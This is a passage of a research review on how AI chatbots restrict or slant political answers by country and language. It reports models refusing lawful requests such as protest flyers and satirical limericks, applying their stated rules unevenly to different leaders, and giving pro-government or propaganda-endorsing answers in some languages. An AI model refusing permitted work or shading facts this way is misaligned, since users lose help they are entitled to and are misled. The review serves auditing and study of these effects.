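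Using VPNs adds uncertainty. Some providers misreport where their servers are, so Lipphardt and colleagues checked the locations against a database. They also needed three providers: AdGuard for China, ExpressVPN for Cuba and Iran, and Proton for the other nine countries. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of ordinary web traffic in 14 countries, found that the choice of VPN can substantially change which countries' servers a page contacts, especially in Chile, Argentina, Sweden, Italy and France. In the AI study, a difference between China and Germany could likewise come from the VPN provider.

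### What the judges counted as soft moderation

The researchers' own classifier detected soft moderation in 53.92 percent of answers. The two general-purpose models given the same answers detected it in 15.72 percent (Google's model) and 16.68 percent (OpenAI's).

The classifier's training explains part of this. The researchers wrote 102 harmless prompts, such as "Today's weather is sunny", and took 102 provocative ones from their collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt 100 times. The researchers apparently used the answers to provocative prompts as examples of soft moderation and the others as examples of normal answers, along with material from two existing safety datasets. A classifier can do well on such examples by recognising a sensitive subject, whether or not the answer withholds anything. Testing on held-out examples, where it was 98.7 percent accurate, would not expose this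 problem because those examples came from the same collection.

But the classifier must be detecting more than the subject. WizardLM, an uncensored model included for comparison, answered statements on the same subjects, and the classifier flagged only 13.16 percent of its answers, a smaller share than either general-purpose judge flagged.

The larger problem is the definition of moderation. When someone told Gemini 2.0 Flash that gay people are a burden on society, it disagreed and gave reasons. The two general-purpose judges labeled this a normal answer, but the classifier labeled it moderated. The researchers accept the classifier's label because the model did not engage with the user's view on the user's terms. Open disagreement like this is not a restriction as this report uses the term.

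Two of the researchers' annotators checked over 12,000 classifications and found the classifier right in 91 percent of cases. This check tests whether the classifier applies the researchers' definition, but gives little evidence about whether the definition is sensible. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) later ran the same classifier on 400 new answers, and it agreed with human judges only about 60 percent of the time. The humans counted around 57 percent of those answers as moderated, and the classifier counted 70 percent. Two judges labelling answers at random at those rates would agree about 53 percent of the time.

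The majority vote limits the effect of the classifier's mistakes, since an answer that only the classifier flags does not count as moderated. By that rule, Gemini's defence of gay people should have counted as unmoderated. Other replies of the same kind did count as moderated. When one statement praised anorexia and insulted fat people, Gemini answered that it couldn't agree and that anorexia is a serious illness. The judges classed this as an "ethical objection", the most common type of soft moderation in the study.

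*Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship* (Lipphardt, 2025), a dissertation that includes the 12-country test, prints the instructions for the general-purpose judges. The instructions also let the judges mark an answer as moderated because it contained a false claim, missed the point or asked the user to clarify. A model that simply knows little about Egyptian politics would therefore get a higher moderation rate.

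A loose definition cannot create a difference between countries by itself, because it raises the rate everywhere. But it does mean that the average of 29.8 percent cannot be read as the share of answers in which a model withheld something. It also makes the comparison between models less informative, because Claude's high rate may partly reflect how readily it argues with hateful statements.

### DeepSeek online and on the researchers' servers

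DeepSeek V3 was the only model the researchers tested both through its company's API and on their own machines. The comparison could show how much of the restriction comes from the company's service and how much from the model, but the paper contradicts itself about the result.

According to the abstract, soft moderation was 15.2 percent higher, in relative terms, when the researchers ran the model locally, and the conclusion also describes the local version as more restrictive. But the results section reports more soft moderation online, at 26.8 percent against 23.2 percent locally, and gives the same relative difference of 15.2 percent. Hard moderation was slightly lower online, at 3.5 percent against 4 percent locally.

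The results section is probably right, because it gives the actual rates and other figures in the paper are consistent with it. For example, the moderation rate for statements about religion in China was 41.4 percent online and about 24 percent locally.

Even then, the overall difference in soft moderation is only 3.6 points. An extra filter or hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers could cause it, but so could different default settings, since the researchers left each system's defaults unchanged. Most of the moderation remained when they ran the model locally. The local DeepSeek and two Qwen models together moderated 36 percent of answers about China, compared with 22.34 percent for the other local models. One would expect this if Chinese developers build restrictions into the model, as the national standard requires.

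DeepSeek was also the only model that answered from all 12 countries, so the availability problem doesn't affect its results by location. Lipphardt reports that when the researchers connected from China, DeepSeek's rate of soft moderation was 41.15 percent for statements about Chinese politics, about the same as for India (42.31 percent) and Iran (41.92 percent). The rate was lower for Germany (33.85 percent) and the United States (29.62 percent). The model may protect several governments, or the statements about India and Iran may have been more provocative.

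Some of these figures look more dramatic than they are because they are based on small groups of statements. For example, the dissertation reports that DeepSeek moderated every answer in the Chinese hate-speech category, but that category contained only three statements.

In tests from February 2025, Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese assistants' input filters worked identically in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. For those products, this is better evidence on whether location matters, though the tests covered far fewer places.

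### Tests of the consumer apps

All the figures from the 12-country study are for APIs, not the apps and websites that most people use. If OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to Emirati law, as it planned to do, a test of the API from Abu Dhabi could easily miss the change.

*Dual Standards* is an attempt to measure the difference between the two. In October 2025, the researchers put 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the API and once through the website, all from California. They concluded that the websites were consistently more restrictive. How large the difference was depends almost entirely on who judged it:

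| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The human annotators saw no difference in moderation in at least 90 percent of cases. The remaining differences, six statements against four and three against one, could be chance, particularly as the researchers asked each question only once. But ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. An API test therefore may not show how the app would answer, though this study does not establish that apps refuse more.

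Testing the websites directly is slow. The researchers had to enter every statement by hand after the sites blocked their automated browser. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), another team automated chatbot websites but limited itself to 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, collecting the 75,364 answers that Lipphardt and colleagues got from DeepSeek's API would take about 63 days non-stop. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automation, even for research.

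Even so, researchers have begun to test the websites from chosen countries. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, used automation to ask ChatGPT and Gemini each of 117 questions three times without logging in. It connected only from the Netherlands, through home internet addresses, which a company is less likely to recognise than the data-centre addresses of a typical VPN.

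*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) comes closer to a test across countries. Before the European Parliament elections, researchers questioned two language models from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, also through home IP addresses. They set each browser to the local language, as a real user would. Because location and language changed together, a difference between Poland and Portugal could come from either.

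Two other large studies did not test the effect of location, although they sound as if they did. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how accurately ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found frequent misrepresentation of news in every country and language, but the study was not designed to detect restrictions.

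The other is *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a Media and Journalism Research Center study that tested the free versions of eight chatbots during 2025 with questions about 15 countries. The published method does not give the evaluators' locations, so the study cannot show whether a user's location matters.

It is more useful on soft restrictions, because it doesn't use one model to judge another. For each of 30 topics, such as elections in Egypt or the health system in Romania, one expert wrote or checked a short reference text. Other experts then compared the chatbots' answers with that text and scored them from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The evaluators asked the questions in English and in local languages.

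Countries with more political freedom did not consistently score higher. Egypt had one of the highest average scores, above 4.1, while Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Several chatbots described in detail how the Egyptian police persecute gay people. Differences of this size may not mean much, since the topics varied by country and some countries' evaluators may have been stricter than others.

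The experts' notes on what was missing are more informative than the scores. On Egyptian elections, some chatbots explained the president's dominance but were vague about how the state disqualifies or imprisons challengers, which looks like a soft restriction. But on Romanian healthcare, the chatbots mostly left out a series of hospital fires and several corruption scandals, and it is hard to think of a government rule that would explain that. Dragomir and colleagues think chatbots describe institutions better than recent events and scandals, and do best where plenty of material is available in English. If so, some of the vagueness about Egypt's jailed candidates may come from these general weaknesses rather than from a restriction.

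## Keeping the user in one place and changing the country or language of the question

Lipphardt and colleagues moved the user from country to country and could not reach the same models everywhere. An auditor can avoid that problem by staying in one place and changing the question. In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent thousands of English-language requests from Australia and varied the country they were about. Other researchers have kept the subject the same and changed the language.

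### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

The Board chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions, whose governments enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The five "permissive" ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each jurisdiction had four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

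Seven request templates covered three kinds of task. Two were requests for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were questions requiring a yes or no answer: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were requests for a justification of violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

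With ten models and five repetitions, the total was 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 usable answers. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The Board shortens some of these names, so the "Claude Sonnet 4" in its charts and in press coverage is Sonnet 4.5.

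To label refusals, reviewers sorted 1,090 answers by hand and used them to build a separate automatic classifier for each template. They checked the classifiers on 390 new answers, each judged independently by two people who couldn't see the classifier's decision. The classifiers got 380 right, missing five refusals and wrongly flagging five other answers as refusals. That is far better than the classifier from the 12-country study did on new answers, but the task was easier because each classifier only had to detect whether the model had produced one particular thing, such as a flyer that criticised its target. Since a neutral or flattering flyer counted as a refusal, the Board's refusal rates include some soft restrictions.

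### Refusals to write flyers and poems

The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. The average hides large differences between models, as the figures for eight of the ten show:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
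| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Each percentage comes from up to 200 requests. Google made both the model with no refusals and one with a 29-point gap, so the company's general policy cannot fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of requests whichever group the country was in, which looks like a general reluctance to write political material.

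The Board also estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. It put the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions. The raw percentages give a smaller ratio:

(0.34 / 0.66) / (0.14 / 0.86) = 3.2

The two differ partly because pooling models that never refuse with models that often do makes the contrast look weaker. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 8.6 is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, largely because the thousands of answers come from only ten jurisdictions.

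A cruder check treats each jurisdiction as a single data point. When the ten jurisdictions are ranked by refusal rate, only Taiwan is out of place, in fifth position just ahead of one restrictive jurisdiction. Of the 252 ways to pick five jurisdictions out of ten, only two would separate the groups at least this well. If the Board's grouping had nothing to do with refusals, a result like this would occur about 0.8 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the five restrictive jurisdictions may share something besides their speech laws.

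Taiwan's position is mainly due to Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, against an average of 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5 and 47.5 percent. Taiwanese law cannot be the reason, because Taiwan protects political speech well. These models may treat the whole subject as delicate because China claims the island. (The Board's table on Taiwan contradicts its own text for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, apparently because rows are mislabelled, but the Claude figures agree with the text.)

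### Rules that the models applied to some leaders only

The results for flyers about named leaders show the inconsistency most plainly. This table gives the number of requests, out of five, that each model did not fulfil:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
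| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Claude declined to write a flyer against Erdogan, saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini said it did not produce content attacking world leaders when asked about Xi, but it produced such content about six of the others. A user who saw only one of these refusals would think the assistant applied the same rule to every leader.

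Gemini also refused all five flyers against Norodom Sihamoni, the King of Cambodia. For almost all requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté. But a country's laws do not predict Gemini's behaviour well. Turkey also enforces laws against criticising its leaders, and both Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan.

Five requests per leader can establish only extreme differences. If three refusals fell at random among ten requests, five about Xi and five about Erdogan, all three would be about Xi one time in 12, so Gemini's result for those two leaders could be chance. If there were five refusals, all five would be about Xi only one time in 252.

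### Opinions about governments

The models refused 41 percent of requests for a yes or no opinion, for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. They refused 94 percent of requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 61 percent and 89 percent respectively.

When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that the user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one. The odds of their saying that there were no good reasons to protest were about 5.5 times as high for restrictive governments as for permissive ones. The Board found that the models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 133 of 232 anti-protest answers about restrictive jurisdictions (57 percent) and 18 of 145 about permissive ones (12 percent). Models that rarely refuse have more influence on these results because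 only actual answers are counted.

DeepSeek's models differed from the rest on China. V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers, and R1 did so in 84 percent of its 56 answers. But R1 favoured Turkey's authorities only 2 percent of the time, which suggests that it doesn't simply defer to governments that punish criticism, as Turkey's does.

### An Australian user and a protest in Thailand

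Australia was not one of the ten jurisdictions, and a person there may lawfully have a flyer against the Thai king. These refusals therefore affected a user whom the Thai law does not bind. In that sense, the study shows restrictions that depend on the country discussed.

The Board's study cannot show local filtering because nobody sent the same requests from Bangkok. The results would look the same whether or not Google applied extra rules to users in Thailand. The Board says it did not set out to test the effect of location or language.

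The Board's illustration goes a little further than its test. In the illustration, people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia find AI models less willing to help. But the flyer template began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction being criticised, and didn't mention Australia. A model could reasonably have treated the request as coming from someone planning to hand out flyers in Riyadh. A request for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane might have got a different answer.

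The Board observed only answers, so it could not identify the cause. It suggests that some of the weaker differences come from associations in the training text, while the more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training on how to respond.

### Safety, training data and the choice of countries

Concern for the user's safety is the most serious alternative to absorbed censorship as an explanation for the refusals. A person in Thailand can go to prison for flyers against the monarchy, and the models often cited risk. They also refused flyers more often than limericks, as one would expect if the refusals were due to the danger of handing out flyers in public.

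The opinion results also support this reading, as neither model appears to refuse out of sympathy for Beijing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but only one of its 31 opinions on China's authorities was favourable. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support a restrictive government, its answer was no, usually on human rights grounds.

Safety does not fully explain the gap. It is hard to see why it would make Claude more cautious about a flyer against Taiwan's president than one against Chile's, or why Gemini and Llama would show no such caution about Turkey. The models' stated reasons are weak evidence in any case. Even a refusal made for safety leaves the user in Australia without a flyer. An auditor could test the safety explanation by repeating the requests with an added sentence saying that the user and the protest are in Brisbane. If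 the gap closed, the models had been refusing because the original requests seemed to put people in danger.

Training data could lead to refusals in two ways. A model that has read many news reports about lèse-majesté trials may connect the Thai king with illegality, even if nobody intended it to. A model may also know too little about a target to criticise it, and the Board would then count its bland flyer as a refusal. Lack of knowledge might matter for Cambodia's king, but it can't explain the refusals about Xi, one of the most written-about politicians in the world.

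The Board picked its restrictive countries partly because they often come up in debates about content moderation, so the models' training data probably includes a lot about their censorship. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classifies these countries as "not free". The sample has no free country that strictly enforces an insult law and no unfree country without one, so it cannot separate the effect of the law from that of repression in general.

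The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and got no immediate reply (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust that it doesn't control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The 30-point gap for Meta's own Llama model also gives little sign of favouritism.

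### State media in the training text

All of the Board's questions were in English. Lipphardt and colleagues had found that language affected answers more than location did. Waight, Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for part of that effect in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six connected studies published in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that governments that control the press in a language also shape what models learn in that language.

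The researchers first looked for state-coordinated news, meaning articles that the Chinese state scripts or curates, in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They matched five-word sequences and found it in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. That was about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

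Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the team tested whether the developers' models had memorized distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The team supplied the first half of each phrase, and the models completed between 3 and 10 percent correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary web pages. The training text evidently included these phrases, though perhaps from other websites that repeated them.

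The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained it further on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated articles and compared its answers with the original model's. When they asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the training had no effect. After 64,000 articles, Osmonbekov reports, the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers. It doesn't show how much the text has shifted any commercial model, because those models are trained on it alongside a vast amount of other material.

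Waight and colleagues then put the same questions about China's leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3 percent of cases. Osmonbekov reports that this figure varied by model, from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The differences can be subtle. Tang reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition of democracy.

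The last study covered 37 countries in which one language dominates. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language than in English if press freedom was low, but there was little difference if the press was free. This counts against the idea that models' answers favour every government in its own language. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated them with newer models, all of which still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much more pro-government the answers were in the local language than in English was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

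A correlation like this could have other causes, because countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much text exists in their languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which covers 195 countries and eight languages, found that models spread more false claims in many languages with little training text and about less developed countries. Poor data might therefore explain some of the pattern across countries, though it is a weaker explanation for Chinese, which has plenty of text.

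Tang reports that Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. If their explanation is right, an assistant can have a country-specific restriction that neither its developer nor any government designed. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the study.

### One language in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English has a drawback, because translating a question always changes it slightly. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this by comparing simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, with the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The sentence stays the same, but the model receives different character codes and was trained on different texts in each script.

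Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers asked seven American models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects. The subjects were 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 topics the researchers picked by hand. They also asked about 491 random nouns as a control. They asked every question ten times in each script.

In one answer written in simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' music, dance and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. Its answer in traditional characters described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

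To measure this at scale, the researchers built a classifier called CensorshipDetector. They trained it on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and on 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules. When they tested it on news articles it had not seen, it labelled 93 percent of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87 percent of *New York Times* articles as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91 percent.

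Answers in simplified characters resembled censored text significantly more often for four of the seven models: GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. But Llama also showed a significant difference for the random nouns, where censorship should not matter, so the difference was specific to sensitive subjects in three models.

Some other results were the opposite of what the theory predicts. With both Claude models, the detector flagged many answers in traditional characters and almost none in simplified ones, so the detector may be responding partly to style. The models also gave more refusals in traditional characters (9,835) than in simplified ones (7,850). Gemini 1.5 Flash caused most of that gap, and without it the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. The researchers say they found censorship bias in every model they tested, but they counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction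 as possible evidence. The findings for GPT-4o and Gemini are more convincing than that general claim.

Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that a user's language, rather than location, predicts how closely answers resemble censored text. Their experiment supports the conclusion about language, but they did not vary location, so they could not test its effect.

### Questions about Putin in Russian

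In the Russian case, the language of the question led chatbots to refuse openly. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later Gemini) political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The questions were about Vladimir Putin's government and, for comparison, the Russian opposition and American and Ukrainian politicians.

Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search would have supplied the information. Its refusals broadly matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks from the Russian internet company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. When the researchers later tested Gemini, it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed. These results don't prove that Google followed Russian orders, because a company that wanted to avoid controversy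 over Putin could have restricted similar subjects.

False answers followed a different pattern and were more common in both Russian and Ukrainian than in English, including from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Kremlin control would not easily explain the increase in Ukrainian, so weaker performance outside English is a likely cause. Bard was also more prone than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky.

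An assistant can refuse questions in one language and answer them falsely in another. Euronews (2026) reported on a test in which the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as whether the massacre in Bucha was staged. Yandex's assistant Alice refused to answer in English. According to the Kyiv Independent, in what appears to be the same test, Alice refused 86 percent of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers, or six out of seven in each case. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that English speakers faced the tighter restriction and would miss the false answers given to Russian speakers.

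Language does not always matter this much. ISD, an institute that studies disinformation, tested five languages and found that language had little effect on how often chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state. The topic mattered more, with chatbots citing twice as many of these sources when asked about peace talks as when asked about Ukrainian refugees. But a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, so two chatbots could cite the same sources and still give opposite answers.

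### Telling a language effect from a country rule

An auditor who compares a typical user in Moscow with a typical user in London changes language and location together, so a habit that the model picked up from Russian text could look like a rule for Russia. Separating the two means also asking in Russian from London and in English from Moscow:

| Cause of the difference | Moving from London to Moscow, same language | Switching from English to Russian, same place |
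|---|---|---|
| A rule based on location | The answer changes | No change |
| A habit from training text in one language | No change | The answer changes |
| A rule that uses language to guess the country | No change | The answer changes |

The last two rows are identical, so this comparison cannot distinguish a trained habit from a deliberate rule that treats language as a signal of country. Asking about other politicians in the same language helps test whether poor command of the language explains a refusal. If an assistant refuses to discuss Putin in Russian but will discuss an American president in Russian, it does not.

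Ahmed and colleagues also asked their questions in English and told the model to answer in simplified or traditional Chinese characters. This narrows the possible explanations, because a rule triggered by the language of the question should have no effect, while a habit tied to writing in simplified characters should remain.

The difference that CensorshipDetector had found disappeared for both Gemini models, so it seems to have depended on the language of the question. It remained for GPT-4o, but this time it also appeared for the random nouns. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a difference for sensitive subjects alone, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). If seven models had no real difference, there would still be a 30 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Google could determine whether Gemini's result came from training or from a rule,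 but outsiders cannot download the model to check.

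## Comparing models built under different laws

Researchers test whether a developer's home law affects what its models say by putting identical questions to models from different countries. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked three Chinese chatbots and two American ones how many people died in the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie refused to answer, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a range of estimates. All five answered when Zhang asked how the Communist Party had improved living standards, so the Chinese chatbots did not avoid all political questions.

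However, companies that share a legal system may also train their models on similar text, serve similar customers and have less computing power than their foreign rivals. Any of these factors could cause a difference between Chinese and American models, so researchers look for patterns that legal restrictions would produce and the other factors would not.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

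Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions. They chose subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media, that Human Rights Watch had covered in its reports on China, or that had their own blocked pages on Chinese Wikipedia. The questions were plain requests for information, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu".

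Four of the nine models were Chinese. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and a version of Llama 2 without its usual restrictions. Newer models have since replaced all nine. The researchers queried them through APIs and generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, so variation between repeated answers is not a serious concern.

The table gives results for questions in Chinese. Lengths are in Chinese characters, exclude refusals, and are averages across the settings Pan and Xu tried for each model.

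| Model and test year | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Length, all questions | Length, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan, 2023 | 60% | 8% | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 36% | 22% | 406 | 591 |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | 32% | 18% | 247 | 322 |
| ChatGLM, 2023 | 10% | 8% | 447 | 457 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 0% | 6% | 516 | 546 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 0% | 6–10% | 982 | 1,114 |

None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

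A "completely inaccurate" answer lacks the key facts. For example, a correct answer about Gao Yu has to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate imprisoned in China, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such errors can also come from a lack of knowledge, and BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about 8 percent of the time, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 percent. But DeepSeek, the newest and most capable of the Chinese models, had the highest inaccuracy rate, which would be odd if lack of ability were the cause.

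Pan and Xu also conclude that the Chinese models wrote shorter answers even when they did not refuse. Most of that gap is due to GPT-4o, which wrote about twice as much as any other model. Without it, the non-Chinese models averaged about 387 characters and the Chinese models about 359.

Comparing each model with itself is more informative. DeepSeek's answers to the full set of questions were 31 percent shorter than its answers to the less sensitive ones. The difference was 12 percent for GPT-4o and 2 percent for ChatGLM.

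### Testing the other explanations

The models generally refused less in English than in Chinese, but Pan and Xu found that changing the language mattered much less than switching between a Chinese and a non-Chinese model. This is evidence against Chinese-language training text as the cause of the refusals. If it were the cause, asking in English should have removed most of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model can apply in English what it learned in Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues also found signs of Chinese censorship in some American models, so American models are an imperfect baseline.

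The 30 less sensitive questions test whether the Chinese models refused questions simply because they knew less or served customers with different tastes. They covered subjects such as Deng Xiaoping, George Orwell's *1984* and China's law against domestic violence. A model that knew little about China should have struggled with these questions too, but the Chinese models refused far fewer of them. However, Pan and Xu had checked that Baidu returned information on these subjects, so the Chinese models had probably seen more text about them than about the more sensitive ones. Gaps in the training text could therefore still explain part of the result.

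The ChatGLM model tested was based on a version released before China's AI rules took effect in August 2023, which allows a possible comparison over time. It refused much less than the other three models. Pan and Xu call this only suggestive, because ChatGLM also had academic origins.

Newer results give another reason for doubt. Z.ai, the company behind ChatGLM, has since released GLM 5.2, and Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, found few signs of political restriction in it. In July 2026, they asked models to write social media posts in English promoting 50 uncontroversial claims and 50 factually grounded claims that were critical of China. One of the critical claims was that the Chinese military had violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows how often each model wrote a post without weakening the claim:

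| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point fall suggests that some models become more cautious about any contentious claim. DeepSeek's and Kimi's falls of 55 to 78 points are much larger. Z.ai works under the same Chinese law as the developers of DeepSeek and Kimi, so the law alone does not determine how restricted a model is. ChatGLM's low refusal rate in 2023 may have had more to do with its developer than with its release date.

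Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China sent to Kimi K3. Kimi wrote posts for about 48 of the other 145, or a third, so the API's filter accounts for only part of the fall.

### Few companies, many answers

Pan and Xu collected well over 100,000 answers, but developers' home laws differ only between companies. Their five non-Chinese models came originally from two companies, OpenAI and Meta. The models from all four Chinese companies refused more often than those from either American company. If nationality made no difference, the two American companies would still have the lowest refusal rates by chance one time in 15.

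Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They compared how four Chinese and four American models responded to political requests and to other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, as one would expect if the Chinese models had specifically political restrictions. They then tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese". About 17 of the 70 gave a difference at least that large (p = 0.243), so the result could easily be due to chance.

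Their other experiment avoids comparing companies by changing only the names of the cities and the government in requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China. General caution or weak ability cannot explain this, because both would affect all three versions.

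The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the purpose was to support the government. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found about deleted social media posts, and a filter that only blocked criticism would be unlikely to produce it. However, the models also refused some requests that merely criticised the government. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot show whether regulation caused any of this.

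### Moderation for a home audience

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, included Russian, French and Israeli models as well as Chinese and American ones. They asked 2024 versions of 14 models about 2,371 political figures, using requests that began "Tell me about" in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers they analysed were refusals.

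A company that moderates mainly for its home audience might refuse more in the home language, about politicians from home, or both:

| Model | More refusals in the home language | More refusals about people born at home |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT (Russia) | Yes | Yes |
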